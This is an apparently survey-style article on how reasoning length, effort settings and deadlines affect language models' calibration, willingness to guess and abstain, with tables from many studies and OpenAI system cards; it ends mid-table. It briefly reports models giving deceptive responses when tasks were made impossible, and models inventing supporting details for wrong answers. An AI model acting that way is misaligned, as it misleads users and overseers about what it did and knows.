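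They then varied the thinking budget of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0 to 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, its average answer was 6% too high without thinking and 21.3% too high with a budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, the excess grew from 15.6% to 35.6% as the budget rose to 320 tokens. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. With 300 statements, each accuracy figure has a standard error of almost 3 percentage points, so the early gain may be noise.

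Lacombe and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning impairs confidence calibration, but the model was predicting experts' confidence in scientific statements, not its confidence in its own answers. If it labels a statement "high" that experts rated "medium", it counts as overconfident, even if it has little confidence in that label. The result does show that longer reasoning led the model to overstate how certain the science is, which could mislead readers.

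Success in this task may also depend more on noticing wording than on weighing evidence. When Lacombe and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3 the whole list, it wrote a short program that chose labels by keyword, such as "medium" for statements containing "suggest". The program was right 40.7% of the time, about as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking. A small classifier trained on other IPCC statements was right 53.7% of the time, more often than any of the language models without search.

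With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7%, the highest of any model without search, to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this as evidence that access to information matters more than reasoning. However, the IPCC prints each label in brackets right after the statement, so a search that finds the statement can also find the answer.

Search was less useful when nobody had published the answer. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked models for statistics that the team had computed from raw data, such as the share of Germans who are extremely conscientious. In a small test, models did better with search on only 39.8% of the questions they answered both with and without it.

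Hobor and colleagues also asked each model for a range that was 95% certain to contain the true value, which requires the model to judge its own estimate. The true value fell within these ranges only 9–44% of the time. Across nine reasoning models, higher effort produced wider ranges, but these did not contain the true value significantly more often. Two models without a thinking budget were similarly overconfident, so longer thinking did not cause the problem.

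Their results also show how a budget sweep can mislead. A DeepSeek model given 2,000 thinking tokens often used them all before answering, and gave no valid answer to 88.8% of the questions. Its median error on the rest was 5.9%. With 16,000 tokens, it answered every question and its median error rose to 24.2%, largely because it had finished only the easier questions on the smaller budget.

### Reasoning that builds on an early guess

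Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, propose a mechanism by which thinking could cause overconfidence. They call it hypothesis lock-in:

1. The model's first few tokens of reasoning commit it to an answer.
2. Each later token depends on the text so far, so support for that answer becomes more likely than objections to it.
3. The model then states its confidence after a long text that mostly supports one answer.

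In the pure form of this model, reasoning never changes the answer. Suppose the first guess is right 60% of the time, and longer reasoning raises average confidence from 70% to 90%. Accuracy stays at 60%, so overconfidence grows from 10 to 30 percentage points. Hiremath and Hiremath expect real language models to correct some mistakes first, so calibration error should fall at small budgets and rise at larger ones.

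One study tested Llama-3.1-8B on 47 trick questions, such as whether all C are A, given that all A are B and all B are C. Four prompts set the amount of reasoning, from answering directly to exploring several approaches and checking the work. Mean confidence in the table is accuracy plus the reported gap.

| Reasoning | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy | Mean confidence | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
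| None | 46.1% | 0.493 | 95.4% | 0.044 |
| Light | 73.2% | 0.249 | 98.1% | 0.104 |
| Medium | 65.3% | 0.336 | 98.9% | 0.050 |
| Heavy | 73.9% | 0.245 | 98.4% | 0.015 |

The ECE values in the last column can't be right if they describe the same responses as the gaps, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. Without reasoning, that gap is 0.493, so ECE must be at least 0.493. If the gaps are right, heavy reasoning halved overconfidence, because accuracy rose by 28 points while confidence was already near its maximum. If the reported ECE values are right, calibration was worst with light reasoning and best with heavy reasoning, which also doesn't match the predicted pattern.

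Only 42% of all responses contained a usable answer and confidence figure, and Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that excluding the rest may have removed the more hesitant ones. The heavy prompt also asked for checks, so its effect can't be attributed to length alone. The best sign of lock-in is that some errors persisted. For example, the model wrongly answered "yes" to the question about A, B and C with 100% confidence, both without reasoning and after a brief chain of thought.

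*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models at several thinking budgets on three sets of factual questions. For most models, more thinking did not consistently improve accuracy. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reasoned more than eight times longer on SimpleQA, the share of questions it answered incorrectly rose by 25 percentage points. At lower effort, it had declined to answer 95.0% of the newly wrong questions. The prompt told it to answer only when sure, so each extra attempt implied more confidence.

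In one chain of thought, gpt-oss-20b first guessed that a researcher received an honour "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and became "fairly sure" of the date. *TRAPSBench* found similar inventions when models answered unanswerable questions about videos. In 87–99% of the confident wrong answers it classified, the model had described something that wasn't in the video.

Zhao and colleagues also report that wrong answers first appeared 45.7% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort reasoning was over eight times longer, so the model probably wrote more tokens before guessing, despite the lower percentage. It also wrote more after the guess, which left more room for invented support.

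Longer thinking can make a model less willing to guess, even when it can't supply the missing fact. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers on SimpleQA fell by 4.4 percentage points when it thought longer, and in 93.1% of the cases where it avoided an error, it declined to answer rather than finding the right answer.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) tested stated confidence more directly, using questions that models got wrong at every reasoning level. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals the average stated confidence. That average rose by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Claude from low to high reasoning. Longer reasoning raised confidence in wrong answers, but this doesn't show that calibration got worse overall, because confidence in right answers may also have justifiably risen.

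### When to answer and when to abstain

In mathematics, longer reasoning can produce an answer that the model didn't have before, so a larger budget may justify answering more questions. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, tested this on the 30 AIME problems from 2024. They used DeepSeek-R1-32B, the model that Podolak and Verma tested, and another open reasoning model, s1-32B. They used the same "Wait" method to make each model reason for between 500 and 8,000 tokens, and accepted an answer only if its probability exceeded a threshold of 0, 0.5 or 0.95.

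As the budget grew, DeepSeek-R1-32B solved more problems, and the average probability it assigned to its right answers rose. With a high threshold, it answered few problems at small budgets and more at large ones, but its accuracy on the problems it answered sometimes fell as the budget grew. Suppose a model answers five problems on a small budget and gets all five right, then answers 20 on a larger budget and gets 16 right. Its accuracy on answered problems falls from 100% to 80%, but it solves 11 more problems.

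Whether that is an improvement depends on the cost of an error. Jurayj and colleagues gave one point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and subtracted 0, 1 or 20 points for a wrong answer. For the invented example, the scores are:

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Small budget: 5 right | Large budget: 16 right, 4 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 12 |
| 20 | 5 | −64 |

In the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, a penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, and a penalty of 20 to a threshold of about 0.95.

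With a penalty of 1, both models scored much better when only answers with a probability above 0.95 were accepted than when every answer was. The two had similar accuracy when they answered everything, but at larger budgets DeepSeek-R1-32B scored substantially higher with the threshold. Its answer probabilities were evidently more useful for deciding when to abstain. The value of a larger budget therefore depends on the model's training, even when accuracy is similar.

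High answer probability is a poor reason to stop a model partway through its reasoning. In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Temporal Reasoning Aggregation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) gave a small DeepSeek reasoning model hard mathematics problems. They asked for a provisional answer at each step and stopped the model once that answer's probability was high enough. Accuracy was 44%, compared with 55% when the model finished reasoning. In the full runs, later reasoning overturned many confident wrong answers, which couldn't happen under the pure lock-in model.

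A better rule was also based on whether the provisional answer stayed the same over several steps. Li and colleagues used it to cut reasoning tokens by 25–30% on average, but accuracy fell by 1–2 points.

### Answers that change or scatter

Longer reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested the same two 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems, with forced budgets of up to 16,000 tokens. On one problem, DeepSeek-R1-32B reached the right answer, 220, within 4,000 tokens. By 8,000 tokens it had changed the answer to 198 to correct a supposed overcount.

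The paper reports that harmful changes like this outnumber helpful ones beyond about 7,000 tokens, but its counts contradict its accuracy figures. Between any two budgets, helpful changes minus harmful ones must equal the gain in right answers. From 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, the paper counts 43 helpful and 61 harmful changes, a net loss of 18 right answers on 60 problems. That would lower accuracy by 30 points, yet the reported accuracy rose from 53.8% to 54.9%.

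The accuracy figures do support diminishing returns. Accuracy rose from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 46.5% at 4,000 and 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9%. That last drop is about half a problem out of 60, so it is weak evidence that extra thinking did harm.

To check whether forcing the length had lowered accuracy, Zhou and colleagues also looked at responses that DeepSeek-R1-32B had ended by itself. It was right in 71.9% of responses under 4,000 tokens and 44.7% of those over 12,000. But models write more about harder problems, so this difference doesn't show that length caused the errors. A fairer test would compare short and long responses to the same problem.

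Forcing a model to think longer can also make its answers less certain. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) repeatedly added "Wait" to the reasoning of three small DeepSeek models. On GSM8K, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% at 385 tokens to 87.3% at 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. After each "Wait", they sampled several final answers from the same chain of thought and calculated their entropy, which rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by 6,136 tokens. If they used natural logarithms, 2.79 is the entropy of about 16 equally likely answers.

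Under lock-in, the final answers should instead become more alike, because the reasoning builds on an early guess. The scatter may come more from confusion than from considered doubt, because reasoning full of inserted "Wait"s is unlike what a model normally produces.

Ghosal and colleagues call even the early gain in accuracy a mirage. They illustrate this with a model whose answers follow a bell curve with variance v. The reward follows another bell curve with variance r, and the centres are a distance d apart. The expected reward is

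exp(−d² / (2(v + r))) / √(2π(v + r))

which is highest when v + r = d². If d = 2 and r = 1, the expected reward is 0.07 at v = 0.25, 0.12 at v = 3 and 0.09 at v = 15. More spread therefore helps and then hurts, although the model's typical answer never gets any closer to the right one.

This shows that spread alone could cause the rise and fall, but not that it did. A bell-shaped reward gives partial credit for near misses, while a mathematics problem has one right answer. Some of the early gain could also come from real corrections. The evidence for using the tokens differently is stronger. When the model used about 16,000 tokens on separate chains and took a majority vote, its accuracy was 10.1 points higher than with ordinary thinking, while adding "Wait" lowered it by about 12 points.

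### Why the results conflict

| | Task | What "confidence" is | How researchers set the length | Result of more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | Mostly facts, for Qwen3 | Stated confidence in own answer | Switch | Usually better calibrated |
| Podolak and Verma | Facts and mathematics | Stated confidence in own answer | Forced | Better at separating right from wrong |
| Lacombe and colleagues | Experts' labels | Guess at experts' confidence | Budget setting | Further above the experts' |
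| Hobor and colleagues | Unpublished statistics | Range around own estimate | Effort or budget setting | Still far too narrow |
| *Reasoning about Uncertainty* | Questions always answered wrongly | Stated confidence in own answer | Reasoning level | Higher |
| Zhao and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b | Facts | Willingness to answer | Effort setting | More wrong attempts |
| Jurayj and colleagues | Mathematics | Answer probability | Forced | Higher for right answers |
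| Ghosal and colleagues | Mathematics | Spread of final answers | Forced | Less certain |

The finding by Lacombe and colleagues is consistent with the on-off comparisons, because a model can overrate the experts' confidence while judging its own answers well. The rise in confidence on wrong answers is also consistent with those comparisons. Suppose longer thinking raises average confidence from 70% to 95% on right answers and from 65% to 75% on wrong ones. The model is now more confident in its errors, but its confidence is probably a better guide to which answers are right.

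Different measures can give different results for the same text. When Gani and colleagues compared wording with internal confidence, the correlation across chains was 0.631 if they estimated internal confidence from token probabilities, but 0.104 if they resampled individual steps and checked whether the samples agreed. The match between wording and internal confidence improved along the chain in QwQ-32B but declined slightly in a smaller DeepSeek model.

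The task matters because more reasoning can solve a mathematics problem but can't supply a missing fact. Yet Yoon and colleagues, and Podolak and Verma, found that reasoning also improved models' stated confidence on factual questions, with little change in accuracy. On these questions, reasoning seems to help by bringing up alternative answers, and about 200 tokens were enough for most of the gain in Podolak and Verma's test. Zhao and colleagues note that turning thinking on can help even when further thinking adds little. Comparing low with high effort largely misses this first gain, which an on-off comparison includes.

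Forcing models to reason for longer doesn't explain the conflict by itself. Podolak and Verma forced their model to keep reasoning, and its stated confidence still improved. Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted further from the experts even though nobody inserted "Wait" to prolong its reasoning. Forcing is more likely to explain the extreme results, such as the scatter after thousands of extra tokens on a grade-school problem.

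Small budgets can also distort results. Zhao and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 models often couldn't finish their reasoning on small budgets, and that accuracy on SimpleQA rose by more than 6 points between 256 and 1,024 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues used one of the same models and saw both the sharp rise in bias and the lowest accuracy below 1,024 tokens. What they call over-reasoning may therefore be partly an effect of unfinished reasoning.

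## Fast and slow versions of commercial models

Most chatbot users don't set a thinking budget and get whichever version the company serves by default. A company's fast and slow versions usually differ in training as well as speed, like the diagonal cells of the two-by-two table. But companies have now released several generations of each, so it is possible to see how much changes when training improves and speed stays roughly the same.

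### GPT-5's fast and thinking models

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. The router's choice depended on the conversation's type and complexity, whether it needed tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on how often users switched models, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. The AI executive William Falcon told Fortune (2025) that the idea of combining models dates from around 2018 and that outsiders couldn't know whether GPT-4 had already used a router.

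The fast model replaced GPT-4o and the thinking model replaced o3, an earlier reasoning model. To compare all four, OpenAI used prompts representative of ChatGPT conversations and let the models browse the web. Another model, also with web access, then looked for factual errors in the responses. OpenAI reports these results:

| | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
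|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (fast) | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 thinking model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

In the GPT-5 pair, the thinking model's error rate was less than half the fast model's. In the older pair, the reasoning model did no better than the fast one, so thinking time alone does not explain the error rates. GPT-5's fast model also made fewer errors than o3.

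The fast model may have improved partly by making fewer claims, since it made fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o. That can't explain the thinking model's lead over the fast one, because the thinking model made more correct claims and fewer wrong ones. Human checkers agreed with the grading model on 75% of claims, although OpenAI found that the grading model tended to be right about errors the humans had missed. The tiny gap between o3 and GPT-4o therefore means little, but grading noise probably doesn't explain the gap between 12.7% and 4.5%.

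Browsing complicates the comparison because a model with more time can also run more searches. OpenAI repeated the test without browsing, using prompts that ask for biographies of notable people and detailed accounts of concepts and objects. The table shows the percentage of claims that were incorrect, taken from OpenAI's chart. These figures rest on the assumption that the chart's bars follow the order of its legend, which is consistent with OpenAI's statement that the thinking model made over five times fewer errors than o3.

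| | Concepts | Objects | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 1.1% | 5.6% |
| o3 | 5.9% | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| GPT-5 fast model | 0.8% | 1.3% | 6.9% |
| GPT-5 thinking model | 1.1% | 1.4% | 3.7% |

Without web access, GPT-5's thinking model was still more accurate than the fast one on biographies, but not on concepts and objects. Much of its advantage on ChatGPT traffic may therefore have come from using search well. o3's error rate was four to seven times GPT-4o's, even though o3 was the grader and might have been expected to overlook its own mistakes. However, error rates don't measure how much each model wrote, and a model that kept to well-known facts would score well.

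The short factual questions in SimpleQA show more directly how often the models guessed. OpenAI ran them without web access and reports an accuracy and a "hallucination rate" for each model. The two never add up to more than 100%, so the hallucination rate is presumably the share of all questions the model answered wrongly, and the remainder is the share it declined to answer.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
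|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 93% |
| GPT-5 fast model | 46% | 47% | 7% | 87% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 thinking model | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini (small, reasoning) | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 small thinking model | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

GPT-5's thinking model got more questions right than the fast model, but when it didn't have the right answer, it was about as likely as the fast model to guess. The small reasoning models in the last two rows had similar accuracy but differed far more in how often they guessed. o4-mini guessed nearly every time, while its successor declined about half the questions. Since both could reason before answering, the difference most likely comes from training.

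OpenAI says that, to counter the overconfidence that reinforcement learning can teach, it trained the larger thinking model on some tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for instance by disabling a search tool or removing an image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't finish. When OpenAI later removed the images from a set of questions about charts, this model gave deceptive responses 9% of the time, compared with 87% for the older o3. With broken browsing tools, the figures were 11% and 61%.

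On AbstentionBench, Kirichenko and colleagues' set of unanswerable questions, the new model abstained on 53%, compared with 44% for o3. This gain is much smaller, perhaps because many of these questions are less like the tasks used in training.

OpenAI also sold a version called GPT-5 Thinking Pro, which ran the same thinking model with extra parallel computation. Comparing the two versions would have isolated the effect of the extra computation. But OpenAI treated the ordinary version's safety results as a good enough guide and did not repeat the tests on Pro.

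### Why free users lost the router

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped using the router for most of the people who had it. Its *ChatGPT — Release Notes* for 11 December announced the end of "automatic model switching for reasoning" for users on the free plan and on Go, a low-cost subscription. These users would get the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could still select the thinking model from a menu. OpenAI said it made the change "to maximize choice".

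Press reports gave other reasons. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* interpreted the change as a way to save money, since many free users would never check which model they were using. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* summarises WIRED's reporting, in which a source said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Subscribers to the more expensive Plus and Pro plans kept the router.

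The change probably affected most of the reasoning that free users received. According to figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by The Decoder, the router had raised the share of users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. If free users went back to choosing reasoning models by hand as rarely as before, nearly all of them would again have received only fast answers.

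OpenAI soon made the slow model faster too. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in January 2026 the company lowered two of GPT-5.2 Thinking's time settings because it had "observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to the standard setting in February. OpenAI also added an "Answer now" button to ChatGPT, which cuts the reasoning short.

Users' impatience had therefore put time pressure on the models, although mostly at run time. A user notices a two-minute wait immediately but may never notice a wrong date, so a router trained partly on users' preferences, or a company that watches daily use, can easily give too much weight to speed. In August 2026, OpenAI gave free and Go users a newer default model and a "Think" button, and gave paying users a slider to set how much the model thinks. Longer reasoning was again easy to get, but users still had to choose it.

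### Instant models that improve without switching to the slow one

Once the fast model was the default for most users, its accuracy mattered more. Training the fast model could sometimes make switching to a slower one unnecessary. In September 2025, OpenAI's router was sending conversations that showed signs of acute distress to reasoning models. In October, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, as it now called the fast model, and reported that this version handled such conversations as well as GPT-5 Thinking did. The router then began sending them to GPT-5 Instant.

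The name "Instant" also no longer meant that a model never reasoned. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, used what OpenAI called light adaptive reasoning on harder questions. In later comparisons between Instant models, the two models may therefore not have had the same amount of time.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a model that responds faster and has fewer "unnecessary dead ends, caveats, and overly declarative phrasing". OpenAI says the update reflected user feedback about tone and flow. The raters whose choices Zhou, Hwang and colleagues studied tended to reject hedged replies. Tuning a model to please users could repeat this problem with preference training and remove needed caveats along with unnecessary ones.

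The new model gives fewer caveats overall, but in OpenAI's health tests it did not hedge less where the evidence was uncertain. OpenAI scores replies to 5,000 health conversations against criteria written for each conversation. The overall score fell slightly, from 55.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 54.1% for the new model, with replies of about the same length. The new model scored 4.0 percentage points higher on hedging when the uncertainty could not be removed and 4.4 points higher on asking for important missing information, but 10.1 points lower on asking for context before referring someone to medical care.

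GPT-5.5 Instant followed in May 2026. OpenAI presented it as more accurate and more personal, changes that Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) noted could increase people's reliance on ChatGPT. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports significantly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.3 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts:

- conversations that depend heavily on facts;
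- conversations in which users had flagged errors by earlier models;
- medical, legal and financial questions where a correct answer is especially important.

The gains were largest on the third set, which is also better evidence than the second. A new model will tend to do better on conversations in which a company's older models failed, even if it is no more accurate overall, because it will make some of its mistakes in other conversations. OpenAI cautions that none of the sets shows how often errors occur in ordinary use.

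OpenAI says it deploys GPT-5.5 Instant at a low reasoning effort, so the improvement could have come without extra time. Confirming this would require token counts for both models.

The choice of baseline matters as well. OpenAI's test of replies for health professionals now adjusts for length, because a longer reply has more chances to meet the criteria. It deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter replies at the same rate. After this adjustment, the Instant models scored as follows:

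| GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37.6 | 35.7 | 32.9 | 38.4 |

GPT-5.5 Instant scored 5.5 points higher than its immediate predecessor but only 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.1 Instant, so most of the gain made up for earlier losses.

For cybersecurity tests, OpenAI also ran the fast model, GPT-5.5 Instant, at a reasoning effort well above the level that users get. This is close to the rarely tested case of a model trained to respond fast but run slowly. It closely matched the older GPT-5.4 Thinking but did worse than GPT-5.5 Thinking, especially on long tasks. The extra effort evidently didn't make up for all the differences between the two GPT-5.5 models, which may include size as well as training.

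### How often models guess at different effort settings

OpenAI's tests mostly compare its own models. In November 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis published *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that tests many companies' models on 6,000 difficult factual questions. The questions cover 42 topics, including law, health and software. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. This scoring is Kalai and colleagues' threshold rule with t = 0.5.

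The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right:

h = wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This measure, shown in the last column of the SimpleQA table, can be misleading on its own. Suppose a model quickly answers 50 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines 20. Its hallucination rate is 30 of the 50 questions it didn't answer correctly, or 60%, and its net score is 20. With more thought, it gets 70 right and 21 wrong, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate rises to 21 of 30, or 70%, even though it makes fewer errors and its net score more than doubles to 49. The rate measures how readily a model guesses when it lacks the answer, not how often a user will receive a wrong one.

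GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the most accurate models at launch, but they guessed over three times as readily as Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model with a rate below 30%. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model running without reasoning, so it must have declined almost every question it couldn't answer. A fast model can therefore be extremely reluctant to guess, though one that knows very little is of limited use.

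The next table shows the 2026 results for models at high effort settings. Some cells are empty because the published summaries list only the leading models on each measure. With accuracy A and hallucination rate h as fractions, the net score is 100 × (A − h(1 − A)), so any two of these figures determine the third. "About" marks figures calculated this way.

| | Effort | Right | Net score | Hallucination rate |
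|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spring 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | high | 56% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | 57% | 20 | about 86% |
| **September 2026** | | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | – | 44 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | xhigh | – | 43 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | max | – | – | 51% |
| **Autumn 2026, revised questions** | | | | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | xhigh | 67% | – | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | max | 68% | 46 | about 69% |
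| Claude Opus 5.5 | xhigh | 66% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | max | – | 48 | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | high | about 59% | 54 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | high | – | – | 4% |

The spring figures come from Artificial Analysis' leaderboard at the time, and the autumn ones from the company's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which dropped questions that had become too easy. Scores from before and after that revision aren't comparable.

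Raising the effort within one model changed accuracy or net score by about a point. With 6,000 questions, a net score has a standard error of roughly one point, so GPT-6 Astra's drop from 44 to 43 may be chance. Claude Opus 5.5's results weakly suggest that more effort can reduce guessing. It ranked second on net score at max effort and third on accuracy at xhigh, but neither setting was in the top three on both measures. The higher net score at max effort therefore seems to come from fewer wrong answers rather than more right ones, though the margin is small after rounding.

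These settings all allow a lot of thinking, so the comparison may miss larger changes at the low end. GPT-6 Astra's results on a broader set of tasks, which includes coding, science and office work, show how unevenly the benefit can be spread. Artificial Analysis gives its average time per task and its score at each setting:

| Effort | Minutes per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| low | 3.1 | 43 |
| medium | 6.6 | 52 |
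| high | 8.0 | 55 |
| xhigh | 9.4 | 55 |
| max | 19.2 | 57 |

Raising effort from low to high added 12 points and about five minutes, while raising it from xhigh to max added 2 points and almost ten minutes. Guessing may not follow the same pattern, because the broader tasks reward reasoning and tool use, while AA-Omniscience mostly tests what a model knows. The studies that varied thinking budgets found that extra thinking could make models either more or less willing to guess on such questions. If guessing does follow the pattern, comparing low with high effort would be more informative than comparing xhigh with max.

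Differences between models are much larger. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor GPT-6 Astra, both at max effort, while accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Astra also used fewer tokens than Sol on the firm's broader tasks. If it also used fewer on the factual questions, it guessed far less often than Sol while thinking for less time.

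Effort labels mean different things at different companies, so comparing Google's "high" with Anthropic's "max" doesn't hold time fixed. Even within ChatGPT, OpenAI warns that thinking times aren't directly comparable between models, because it tunes each one separately. The listings for the Claude models also mention a "fallback", apparently a second model that can take over some requests. If so, the scores are for a combination of models.

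Still, the contrast between Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon is too large to be explained by a small difference in effort. Out of 100 questions, Fable at max effort gets about 68 right and 22 wrong, and declines or partly answers the other 10. Carbon at high effort gets about 59 right and fewer than 5 wrong, and declines or partly answers about 37. Fable scores higher under ordinary right-or-wrong grading, 68 to 59, but Carbon scores higher under the benchmark's own rule, 54 to 46. If each wrong answer lost 3 points, as it would with a confidence threshold of 0.75, Carbon would score about 45 and Fable about 2.

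## Agents that are told how long they have

An effort setting changes how long a model reasons without giving it a deadline, but a user can state one, such as "I need this in ten minutes". If models learned from these deadlines the way people do, they might skip checks when time is short and do more when they have longer. They would first have to know how much time is left, then adjust their work to fit it.

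Deadlines matter most for agents. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, in which it chooses an action, such as running code or sending a message, reads the result and chooses again. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, write its total time as

t = Σ (g + w)

where g is the time the model takes to generate text at each step and w is the time it then waits for a tool. Tokens are therefore a poor measure of an agent's time. A set of software tests that runs for a minute may add only a few tokens but use up most of a short deadline.

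### Negotiating against a clock

In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job offer, one as the employer and the other as the candidate. They had to settle seven issues, including salary, start date and location. Each had a private table showing how many points each option was worth to it. At each turn, an agent could accept the latest offer, make a new one or take an outside option worth 4,500 points.

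The pair had 240, 300 or 360 seconds. The software deducted speaking time for each message, at 150 words per minute, and the agents' instructions explained this rule. In one condition, the agents were told only the total time, at the start. In the other, every incoming message also carried a countdown, such as "137 seconds left". The table shows how often GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal. Each cell covers 100 negotiations.

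| Time limit | Limit stated once | Countdown at every turn |
|---|---|---|
| 240 seconds | 0% | 8% |
| 300 seconds | 1% | 33% |
| 360 seconds | 11% | 56% |

The same model reached a deal in 98–100% of negotiations when the limit was five to nine turns instead of a number of seconds, so poor negotiating skill doesn't explain the failures. Without a countdown, the timed pairs exchanged 6.7 messages on average, so they typically had enough turns to reach a deal but didn't reach one.

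The countdown mainly made agents more likely to accept offers. For an offer of the same value under the same time limit, the odds of acceptance were more than six times higher with the countdown. The value of the offers and the total number of words hardly changed. Accepting sooner was the right response here, because holding out nearly always ended without a deal.

When Sehgal and colleagues replaced the countdown with a fixed reminder to act with urgency because the deadline was approaching, agents reached even more deals than with the countdown. The difference was statistically significant at 360 seconds and for the three limits combined. A model can evidently respond to a cue to hurry without any estimate of the time left.

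In later runs, the researchers tried two other prompts. Repeating the total limit at every turn helped GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1-chat-latest a little, though less than a countdown, and didn't help GPT-5-mini. The other prompt told the agents to estimate the elapsed and remaining time themselves before each action. These are the shares of negotiations that ended in a deal, averaged over the three limits:

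| | Limit stated once | Countdown | Model estimates the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 2% | 24% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 35% | 14% |

GPT-5.1-chat-latest could therefore form a useful expectation of the time available, but it rarely acted on one unless the prompt told it to. That instruction could make GPT-5-mini perform much worse. When the researchers stopped deducting speaking time, the model reached a deal in 95–98% of negotiations without the instruction and 21–60% with it.

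Reasoning also takes time that an agent could spend negotiating. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations, with or without a countdown. With thinking on, it wrote around 2,500 reasoning tokens before each message, which left time for only about two messages, and its success rate fell to 0–3%. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before replying, had the highest success rate of the ten model configurations in the original runs. The countdown's benefit was statistically significant in five of the ten.

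### A reward for using the available time

Models can also learn to manage time through training. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which stronger models worked under a time limit, some of them with a timer tool. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on the time taken, t, and the limit, T:

- a late response earns 0;
- a wrong answer on time earns F, a fixed reward for finishing in the required format;
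- a right answer on time earns F + r + λ sin(π/2 × t/T), where r is the reward for accuracy and λ sets the value of using the time.

Suppose F = 0.1, r = 1 and λ = 0.2. A right answer earns 1.18 after a quarter of the available time, 1.24 after half and 1.30 after nine-tenths. The sine curve is almost flat near the deadline, so the model gains little by waiting until the last moment to answer, and it loses the whole reward if it is late.

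This is nearly the opposite of a length penalty, because a check increases the reward for a right answer unless it makes the answer late. But a pause of the same length would increase the reward just as much, because the formula rewards time rather than checking. In one published example, the trained model had 5.31 seconds to find the height of a cylinder. After 1.36 seconds it wrote, "Still plenty of time. The calculation is correct", and gave its answer. The answer was right, but the model's text contains no second calculation, and it left almost four seconds unused.

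To test time management, Ma and colleagues measured how long each model took on each problem without a limit, then gave it 75% of that time. The models could call a timer, and late answers counted as wrong.

| | AIME | GPQA Diamond | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
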